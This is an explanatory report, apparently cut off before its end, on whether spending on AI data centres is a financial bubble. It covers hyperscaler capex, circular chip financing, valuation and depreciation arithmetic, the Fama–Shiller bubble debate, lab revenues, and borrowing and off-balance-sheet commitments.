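# Is AI investment a speculative bubble, and what does short-term funding do to long-term research?

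## What would make AI investment a bubble?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips in data centres. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year building and filling those centres, more than they yet earn from AI, and they borrow a growing share of the money. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the most prominent official comparison so far between this boom and earlier ones that ended badly. The dot-com bubble, a boom in internet shares, collapsed in 2000. The collapse of the subprime bubble, a boom in risky American mortgages, brought on the financial crisis of 2008.

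In the first of those two episodes, shareholders paid too much, and in the second, borrowers could not repay. People who call AI a bubble may mean either of these problems or something else. As a working definition, a bubble exists when asset prices or investment are well above what reasonable expectations of future profit can support. Applying this definition to AI requires knowing whose profit is meant, and therefore who pays whom.

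### Who pays whom

Hyperscalers and AI labs do most of the spending. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies whose main business is building AI models.

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers covered their spending with cash from their older businesses in advertising, retail and cloud computing. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites ECB findings that free cash flow, the cash a company earns from operations minus its capex, turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. They borrow to cover the shortfall. The labs have no older businesses to draw on, so they sell shares to venture capital funds, to technology companies and, since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, to the public.

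A lab spends much of what it raises on renting computing power from a hyperscaler or a specialist cloud company such as CoreWeave. Hyperscalers often sign long contracts to use data centres owned by developers, who then borrow against the promised rent. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana works roughly this way. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The lenders behind such projects include banks and bond investors. Life insurers and private credit vehicles, which lend outside the banking system, hold some of the riskier debt, according to a report by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, that Lichtenberg cites.

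The money then goes from data centres to builders, power suppliers, server manufacturers and, above all, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

Money also enters the chain from customers, such as companies that pay for coding agents and households that pay for chatbot subscriptions. The shares, bonds and leases all depend, directly or indirectly, on future payments from these customers.

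In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Because of this, outsiders can't reliably judge demand for AI by looking at chip sales. Zitron (2026), a critic of the industry, traces the full loop in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*: Nvidia funds OpenAI, OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from cloud companies, the cloud companies buy servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, and the manufacturers buy the chips from Nvidia. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) recounts an early and much-discussed case from September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI committed to filling the resulting data centres with millions of Nvidia chips.

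The terms of these deals change, and the amounts reported in the press can exceed those in signed contracts. Francis (2026), who tracks the deals in *Is there an AI bubble?*, notes that a reported $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI in July 2026 had become a signed guarantee of $105 billion by August. Even so, Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its own customers at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year before. Chip designers also guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral for loans, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, the Chinese business site Yicai's account of the Federal Reserve's report. If the chips later sell for less than the guaranteed amount, the designer pays the difference.

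Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on that chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. The chips are real, and if the lab's customers eventually pay enough, the chipmaker will have made a good investment as well as a sale. If they don't, it loses both the value of its shares and its future orders. Until then, its sales figures look the same either way, which is why the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand "hard to gauge". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise calls AI financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque. The important disagreement is over how much of the money comes from customers outside these circular deals, an amount Zitron thinks defenders of the boom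 exaggerate.

### What a share of future profit is worth

Economists define a bubble by comparing an asset's price with its fundamental value, which is what the asset's future cash payments are worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because an investor could invest today's dollar in the meantime and because next year's dollar may never be paid. If investors require a return of r per year, a payment D due in one year has a present value of D/(1 + r), and the same payment due in two years has a present value of D/(1 + r)². Shiller (2013), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, sets out the simplest model of share prices on this basis, in which a share's price is the expected sum of all its future dividends, each discounted at a constant rate.

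If the payment grows at a steady rate g each year, the sum is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). Provided that r is larger than g, the terms shrink, and the endless series adds up to

P = D/(r − g)

Suppose a share will pay $4 next year and investors require a 9% annual return. If they expect the payments to grow 5% a year, the share is worth 4/(0.09 − 0.05), or $100. The table shows the share's value at other growth rates and how much of that value comes from payments more than ten years away.

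| Expected growth per year | Value of the share | Part of the value that arrives after year ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $80 | 63% |
| 5% | $100 | 69% |
| 6% | $133 | 76% |
| 7% | $200 | 83% |

Raising the growth rate from 5% to 6% raises the price by a third, and going from 6% to 7% raises it by another 50%. The price depends on the gap between r and g, so when the gap is narrow, a small change in either moves the price a lot. Interest rates therefore matter as much as news about AI. If investors require a 10% return instead of 9%, the $100 share drops to $80 with no change in the business.

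No AI company grows at one steady rate forever, and many pay no dividend, so analysts instead forecast free cash flow year by year and add an estimate for the years after the forecast ends. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, say such a forecast for AI infrastructure has to include capex, equipment wear, power, cooling and dependence on a few customers. Two careful people can still look at the same accounts, differ by one or two percentage points on growth, and reach values that differ by half.

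### Three different bubbles

In a price bubble, shares cost more than they are worth. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, where F is fundamental value and B is the remainder. A buyer can reasonably pay for B in the hope of selling it for more. If investors require a 9% return, they will hold $20 of B only if they expect it to be worth $21.80 in a year. If they also see a one-in-ten chance that it vanishes, it has to reach about $24.20 if it survives. So a bubble can keep growing even when investors know it may burst, and the more likely they think that is, the faster it has to grow for them to keep holding it.

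In an investment bubble, companies build more physical assets, such as data centres, than will ever earn back their cost. A credit bubble is excess lending, where borrowers take on loans they will not repay.

Any of these can happen alone. Shares in a chip designer with little debt could trade at twice any reasonable value while every data centre it supplies covers its costs and every lender is repaid. Or a hyperscaler could waste its own profits on too many data centres. Shareholders who saw the waste coming would already have marked the shares down, and since nobody lent anything, nobody would default. A loan can also fail when the data centre it funds is worth building. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in rent with a present value of $11 billion over fifteen years. Its developer borrows $9 billion, due after five years. If lenders have turned nervous by then and refuse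 to renew the loan, the developer has to sell in a bad market and may not raise enough to repay them.

A fall in share prices can lead to trouble in lending. When the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, fell 10% in a week in November 2026, Croucher read the fall as a judgement on how companies finance AI, and warned of much deeper damage if "a valuation problem becomes a credit one". Credit losses can spread further because lenders who lose money may cut off borrowers who did nothing wrong, while shareholders who lose money have less to spend.

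None of the three requires AI to be useless. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that earns $1.2 billion a year for seven years before its chips are obsolete. It earns $8.4 billion in total, so it loses money even before paying interest. If the company goes bankrupt soon after opening the site and a rival buys it for $5 billion, the rival makes a profit. Customers get the same computing power either way. Something like this happened to the telecommunications companies of the late 1990s. Demand eventually caught up with the networks they had laid, as Croucher notes, but many of the companies did not survive to profit from it.

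The answer can also differ between parts of the industry, and between particular shares, buildings and loans. Wang and Chen argue that chipmakers with large realised revenue are on firmer ground than thin-margin application start-ups or speculative data-center projects.

### Can anyone recognise a bubble in time?

Some economists doubt that the word "bubble" means anything. The best known is Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Shiller, his chief opponent on this subject. *Bubbles Forever*, an essay by Shiller in BRICS Magazine, quotes Fama as saying in a 2010 interview, "I don't even know what a bubble means."

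Fama's view comes from his work on efficient markets, meaning markets in which prices already reflect the available information. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, attributes this to competition. When traders see a sign that a share will be worth more, they buy it until the price catches up, and the price changes that remain are unpredictable. The early evidence was strong. Fama found an average correlation of only 0.03 between one day's price change and the next for the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index between 1957 and 1962.

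Calling something a bubble is therefore a forecast that its price will fall. Investors who could see that a price was plainly too high would sell today. Fama thinks the people who claim to see it are mostly lucky. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2015), he calls most bubbles "twenty-twenty hindsight", because the public celebrates forecasters who turn out right and forgets the rest. According to WNIN's *What's a bubble* (2013), he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles, and Shiller replied that he probably could if he lived long enough.

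The quip reflects a technical difficulty that economists call the joint-test problem. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly. Economists have to calculate it from a model, so a price that looks wrong may only mean that the model is wrong. If the share that pays $4 trades at $133, the price alone can't show why. Investors may expect 6% growth instead of 5%, or they may have become willing to accept a return of 8% instead of 9%, which gives the same price. It is also possible that $33 of the price is a bubble.

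Shiller defines a speculative bubble as a situation in which news of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement "spreads by psychological contagion from person to person". As it spreads, it amplifies stories that seem to justify the rise and draws in newcomers who doubt the real value but envy those who got rich. In his view, these investors are moving together from one plausible theory to another, not going mad, and the rising price keeps the arguments in its favour on everyone's mind. Bubbles can also return after they burst. Shiller points out that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 were all followed by new ones within a few years.

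Shiller also argues that daily data can hardly be used to distinguish a slow bubble from an efficient market, however many observations there are, because a price that drifts far from fundamental value and takes years to return will look almost random from one day to the next. He looked at the size of the swings instead, and found that the American stock market had moved far more than later dividends could explain. On Fama's side, Cochrane (2013) replies that such swings are equivalent to changes in the return that investors require, which can vary for rational reasons. Shiller accepts a version of this equivalence but maintains that his tests are better at detecting a bubble if there is one.

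The two sides disagree more about the word "bubble" than about the facts. *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2018), the slides of Fama's prize lecture, puts "Bubbles" in quotation marks, but it also includes an equation that relates stock returns to the ratio of dividends to price. So returns over several years are somewhat predictable, and the two sides disagree about why.

Fama's objection seriously weakens any claim to know when AI shares will crash. It applies less to working out how much growth a given price requires and checking that against what companies earn, owe and can plausibly sell. This method can't predict the date of a crash, and people can reasonably disagree about the discount rate r and the growth rate g, but it can show that a price depends on something very unlikely happening.

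### Research that pays off late

AI investment also pays for research, whether or not it is a bubble. Research is long-horizon if its payoff is expected after the date by which its funders judge it. A project that needs eight years is therefore long-horizon for a shareholder who watches quarterly profits, but not for a foundation content to wait twenty years.

A data centre may also take years to earn back its cost, but its risks differ from those of a research project. Its owner knows roughly what it will do, can sign up a tenant before construction starts, and can pledge the building and the chips to a lender. A research project may find nothing, competitors may be able to copy anything it does find, and half-finished research is poor collateral.

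Research funding still depends on the same investors, because AI companies pay their researchers out of the same profits, share sales and loans that pay for the chips. When those investors pull back, a company has less money to divide between research and the rent and interest it has already promised to pay.

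## Does AI earn enough to cover its cost?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. In 2024 they took about ten months to spend that much. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the four companies' figures each quarter in *Follow the CAPEX*, the source for most of the table below.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
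| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Fitzgerald puts the share of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, at $51.1 billion for the quarter. That is about 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion total, although the scoreboard's text gives 73%. The total includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. The financial news site Wallstreetcn gives $75.9 billion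 on a narrower count.

Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion in October. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

The companies gave no figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also reports a forecast that spending will "accelerate", and thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Hood's most concrete promise was that Microsoft's free cash flow would stay positive through the financial year ending in June 2027.

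### Profits rise while cash runs down

Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. More than half of that fall came in the final three months. Amazon accounts for a large part of the fall. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months, 29% more than the year before, but its free cash flow went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter.

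Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative one quarter earlier, and its accounts show how cash can fall while profit rises (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion, but cash from operations fell 13%, to $42.3 billion, partly because Alphabet was building up inventory and paying more tax. Capex more than doubled, to $51.4 billion. Even if cash from operations had matched the previous year's $48.4 billion, the company would have spent about $3 billion more than it took in.

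Profit looks healthier than cash flow because of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. Most of the 2026 spending will therefore reduce profits in later years. Spreading costs this way also allowed Amazon to report its highest operating margin ever alongside a cash outflow of $42.4 billion.

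Net profit is an even worse guide, because it combines what the companies earn from customers with changes in the value of their stakes in AI labs. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion in pre-tax non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

### What AI brings in

Three of the four companies rent out computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion, up 39%. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, a quarterly figure that Microsoft had never published before, as Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, notes. (The $63.9 billion for "Microsoft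 Cloud" in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) is a wider category that includes office software.)

Together the three divisions took in about $110 billion in three months. Some of that has little to do with AI, since the same divisions also host websites, databases and payroll systems. None of the three figures shows AI revenue separately.

Meta has no comparable cloud division and has to recover its spending mostly through advertising and new products. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta described its AI model Muse as "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects Muse to become profitable only after running costs fall tenfold and revenue grows.

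The labs are smaller but have grown much faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion.

Readers will more often see these companies' annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. For a company growing this fast, that figure is far above what it has received over the past year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that Anthropic received about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Replacing the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025 gives only about $20 billion for the twelve months to June. The $47 billion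 wasn't false, since second-quarter sales multiplied by four come to about the same, but it was a rate of sales, which can rise or fall.

Sales through partners cause a different problem, because labs can count them in two ways. Suppose a customer buys $100 of a lab's services through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The lab can report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross counting) or $80 of revenue (net counting). It keeps $80 either way, so the choice changes its reported revenue but not its profit. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic uses gross counting.

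The dispute over OpenAI's revenue comes from this difference. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported an annualized figure of $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that the unadjusted figure was $20 billion lower. At the end of November, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. The two labs can be ranked by revenue only if partner sales are counted the same way for both.

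Adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Microsoft $60 of it for computing power, the two companies together report $160 of revenue from the bank's $100. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to paying Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

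Labs can also pay their cloud bills with investors' money. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, so investors were covering about half its costs. If OpenAI had spent all of that investor money on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, it would have made up a tenth of their revenue, but more than a quarter of the increase in their revenue over the past year. OpenAI's actual share is lower, because it also pays its staff and rents computing from other companies. Smaller AI start-ups funded by venture capital add to the share of cloud revenue that comes from investors.

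Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, and partly on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its third-quarter operating margin was 15%, though stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders.

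Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of it is an accounting effect of notes it had issued that convert into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and under accounting rules the company must record that increase as a loss even though it pays nobody.

Its revenue also comes from a fairly wide range of customers. According to Sacra, the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in those nine months, and more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the past year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI revenue is mostly a few companies passing the same money among themselves, although some of those customers are themselves start-ups spending investors' money.

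### What one year of building costs per year

Comparing this year's AI capex with this year's revenue is a common way to argue that AI is a bubble, but it is misleading because equipment bought this year may earn money for years. The comparison sets more than $700 billion of capex against perhaps $110 billion of annualized lab revenue. A server bought in December 2026 earns almost nothing in 2026 and may earn money until 2032. By the same method, a landlord who buys a house for $300,000 and lets it for $20,000 a year would appear to lose $280,000 in the first year, even though the house can keep earning rent.

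A fairer comparison spreads the cost of the assets over the years they last. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. The comparison here assumes that all four companies' capex for 2026 totals $730 billion, the middle of their guidance, and splits the same way. It also assumes that buildings last 20 years on average and that each asset loses the same amount of value every year.

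The servers then cost $474.5 billion and the buildings $255.5 billion. If their cost is spread over six years, the servers lose about $79 billion of value a year. The buildings lose $13 billion a year, for a total of about $92 billion. That total depends heavily on how long the servers last.

| Life of servers | Depreciation of servers per year | Depreciation of buildings per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
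| 6 years | $79 billion | $13 billion | $92 billion |
| 5 years | $95 billion | $13 billion | $108 billion |
| 4 years | $119 billion | $13 billion | $131 billion |
| 3 years | $158 billion | $13 billion | $171 billion |

Alphabet's split may be too favourable to apply to all four companies. According to Yicai, Hood said that about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Applying Microsoft's split to all four would make the total about $100 billion if servers last six years and $192 billion if they last three.

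Depreciation is only part of the cost, since the owners also need a return. If they require a return of r per year on an asset that costs K and lasts n years, the asset has to bring in, each year and after running costs,

C = K × r / (1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ)

Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments. To earn a 10% return, the 2026 purchases have to bring in $139 billion a year if servers last six years and $221 billion if they last three.

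Estimating running costs requires rougher assumptions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion or more to build and equip. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion buys about 14.6 gigawatts. Electricity to run that capacity at full power all year costs about $10 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. Staff, repairs and insurance add about $15 billion a year if they cost 2% of the purchase price.

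| Yearly cost of the 2026 purchases | Servers last 6 years | Servers last 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation | $92 billion | $171 billion |
| 10% return on capital | $47 billion | $50 billion |
| Electricity | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $164 billion | $246 billion |

Electricity is a small part of the cost in this example, though it dominates public argument about data centres. Doubling the price of electricity would add less to the cost than shortening the servers' life from six years to five.

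In the example, every asset starts earning at once and earns the same amount each year. In practice, buildings can take years to finish, and older chips usually rent for less than new ones, so the early years have to bring in more than the average. The example also counts all of the capex as spending on AI, which overstates the cost.

Within those limits, cloud revenue offers a rough test. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. Excluding Meta, which doesn't sell much cloud computing, the 2026 purchases cost roughly $130 billion a year if servers last six years and $200 billion if they last three. The growth in cloud revenue would therefore roughly cover the new equipment with six-year servers but fall well short with three-year servers.

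Comparing new cloud revenue with spending on equipment can overstate the return, because some of the revenue came from equipment bought in 2025 and some has to pay for programmers and sales staff. It can also understate the return, because Alphabet and Microsoft use part of what they build for their own products, such as search and office software, and the cloud figures don't include revenue from those products.

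Each year's equipment adds to the depreciation from earlier years. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year and servers lasted six years, depreciation alone would reach about $550 billion a year by the sixth year. Revenue would have to grow for several years to catch up even if capex stayed flat, and capex is still growing.

### How long does an AI chip last?

How long companies assume their servers will last has become one of the most heated subjects in the bubble debate, because their reported profits depend on it. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by assuming that their equipment lasts too long, which he called one of the more common frauds of the modern era. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the equipment's real useful life is two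 or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 profits would be about 21% too high at Meta and about 27% too high at Oracle, another cloud company.

The profit a company reports depends on how long it assumes its servers will last. For example, a company might buy $6 billion of servers and earn $1.5 billion a year from them before depreciation. If it assumes the servers last six years, depreciation is $1 billion a year and it reports an annual profit of $500 million. If it assumes three years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and it reports an annual loss of $500 million. It has the same amount of cash either way. If it assumes six years and the servers become worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $3 billion at once. For the servers in the $730 billion example, that write-off would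 be about $237 billion.

The companies lengthened their estimates of how long servers last. Around 2020, they typically assumed three or four years. Alphabet moved to four years in 2021 and six in 2023. Microsoft went from four to six in its 2023 financial year. Amazon increased its estimate in steps, reaching six in 2024.

In January 2025, Amazon and Meta moved their estimates of equipment life in opposite directions. Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers and networking equipment back to five years, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. They disagreed even though both had much better information about wear and resale than any outsider.

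Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, saying that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because experience shows the chips stay useful that long, and that its A100 chip, released in 2020, was still in heavy use. A Google executive said the company was running its own seven- or eight-year-old chips at full capacity. CoreWeave, which depreciates its chips over six years, said its A100s were fully booked. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s, Nvidia's 2022 model, ran out, another customer took them at 95% of the original price.

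Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being profitable, and he has a point. Once the owner has paid for a chip, running it makes sense as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if the rent will never repay the purchase price. An old chip also takes up electricity and space that a new one could use to do more work. Huang himself joked in March 2025 that you wouldn't be able to give away chips of the H100's generation once Nvidia's next generation was shipping in volume.

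Rental prices are better evidence of whether AI chips earn back their cost than how busy the chips are. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000 and customers rent it for 80% of the year. To repay the purchase with a 10% annual return, it has to earn about $1.31 per rented hour over six years, or $2.30 over three, before paying for electricity, staff and the building.

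During the shortage of 2023, H100 chips rented for as much as $8 an hour. By late 2024, many were available for around $2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the hourly price on one-year contracts fell to about $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to about $2.35 by March 2026. The H100 had been on sale for more than three years by then, so it should have been close to worthless if its useful life were only two or three years.

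The market for computing power still looked tight in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year contracts. In a normal rental market for ageing equipment, a company that waits and rents by the month should often pay less than one that signs a long contract. Hood was also still describing a shortage.

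The evidence so far is against a chip life of two or three years, but it supports six years less strongly. Old chips hold their value while customers can't get enough new ones, and the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end that shortage. Rents may drop when they succeed, and the fall between 2023 and 2024 shows how quickly that can happen. Chips bought at the peak of the boom would have the most earning years still at risk.

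The evidence falls short of showing fraud. Accounting rules require companies to estimate useful lives, and the companies publish their estimates, so any investor can redo the calculation with a shorter one. For the 2026 purchases, cutting the assumed life from six years to three would add $79 billion a year to the four companies' costs, slightly less than the combined net profit of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in the third quarter. The added cost would hurt profits and grow as the companies bought more equipment, but it wouldn't wipe out their profits in the first year. A specialist like CoreWeave, with no advertising or retail business, has much less room for error.

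### The $600 billion question, two years later

The best-known estimate of how much AI has to earn comes from *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn started with Nvidia's expected sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips are only about half the cost of running an AI data centre. He then doubled it again, to $600 billion of needed revenue, because the companies that rent the chips need a gross margin of about 50% on what they sell. Even with generous guesses about what the large technology companies would earn from AI, Cahn could find only about $100 billion. OpenAI, by far the largest lab at the time, had annualized revenue of $3.4 billion.

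Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion a year. Doubling the annual figure twice, as Cahn's method does, gives about $1.85 trillion. This is slightly higher than his method would give, because it includes Nvidia's sales outside data centres. It is still too low for the whole industry, because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The labs' revenue has grown faster than the target. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue now gives about $118 billion, though the two labs count partner sales differently. Cahn's 2024 target was more than 170 times OpenAI's revenue, and the updated target is about 16 times the two labs' combined revenue.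 However, the dollar gap between target and revenue has more than tripled, from about $500 billion using Cahn's generous revenue guesses to more than $1.7 trillion counting only the two labs' revenue.

Cahn's $1.85 trillion is closer to the revenue that one year's chips need to produce over their whole life than to the revenue AI needs every year, which is how people often read it. Spread over six years, it is about $310 billion a year. The yearly-cost example gives a similar figure. If data-centre owners need $164 billion a year and the labs and software companies that rent from them keep half of what their customers pay, those customers have to pay about $330 billion a year. The two figures are close partly by luck, since Cahn's method covers everyone who buys from Nvidia and leaves out a return for the data centre's owner.

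On either calculation, final customers would have to pay almost three times what OpenAI and Anthropic now collect to cover the equipment bought in 2026. Some of the additional revenue already exists but is hard to measure, such as revenue from better-targeted advertising at Meta and Google, or from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, whose sales Microsoft did not report separately in October. But revenue also has to cover the equipment bought in 2025, and if purchases continue at the present rate for six years, the amount needed each year rises to the full $1.85 trillion.

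## Who lends the money, and who would bear the losses?

For years the largest technology companies hardly needed lenders. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long carried much less debt than other American companies. Now their capital spending on AI exceeds the cash from their older businesses. They could sell new shares, but that would give away part of any future profit. Borrowing spreads the cost over the years in which a data centre earns money, though it exposes lenders as well as shareholders to the risk of losses.

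### How much they have borrowed

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve's financial stability report included its first section on data-centre debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to "advanced computing" by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.) A pension fund that buys a broad range of new corporate bonds is therefore lending to the AI industry on a large scale, even if its managers doubt AI's prospects.

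The Fed puts outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion. That figure excludes private credit, which is harder to measure because funds negotiate the loans directly with borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in January that private credit funds had lent AI-related companies over $200 billion, almost 8% of all the funds' loans, though the estimate also includes loans to cloud and "big data" companies.

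These funds charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate, nearly the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with AI companies' very high share prices. They suspect that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But an ordinary interest rate and a high share price could both be reasonable for a company with an ordinary chance of default and a small chance of huge profits. Its lenders get the same interest whether it merely survives or becomes enormous, while its shareholders get the whole gain.

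Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. Investors had still absorbed the new euro bonds smoothly, and the effect on other borrowers was small. The ECB expects much more AI borrowing, from a broader range of companies, and few of the new borrowers will be as profitable as Microsoft or Alphabet.

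### Promises that don't count as debt

Bonds and loans are only part of what the companies have agreed to pay. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) describes how companies finance a rising share of AI spending with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that the companies have signed but that haven't started. The other $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, such as chipmakers' guarantees of their chips' resale price.

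The same seven companies have roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above $800 billion by mid-year, while Fed governor Michael Barr expected it to pass that level before the end of the year.

Adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion would be a mistake because the Fed didn't discount the future payments. Rent of $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $97 billion today. A company may also never have to pay on a guarantee. Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value".

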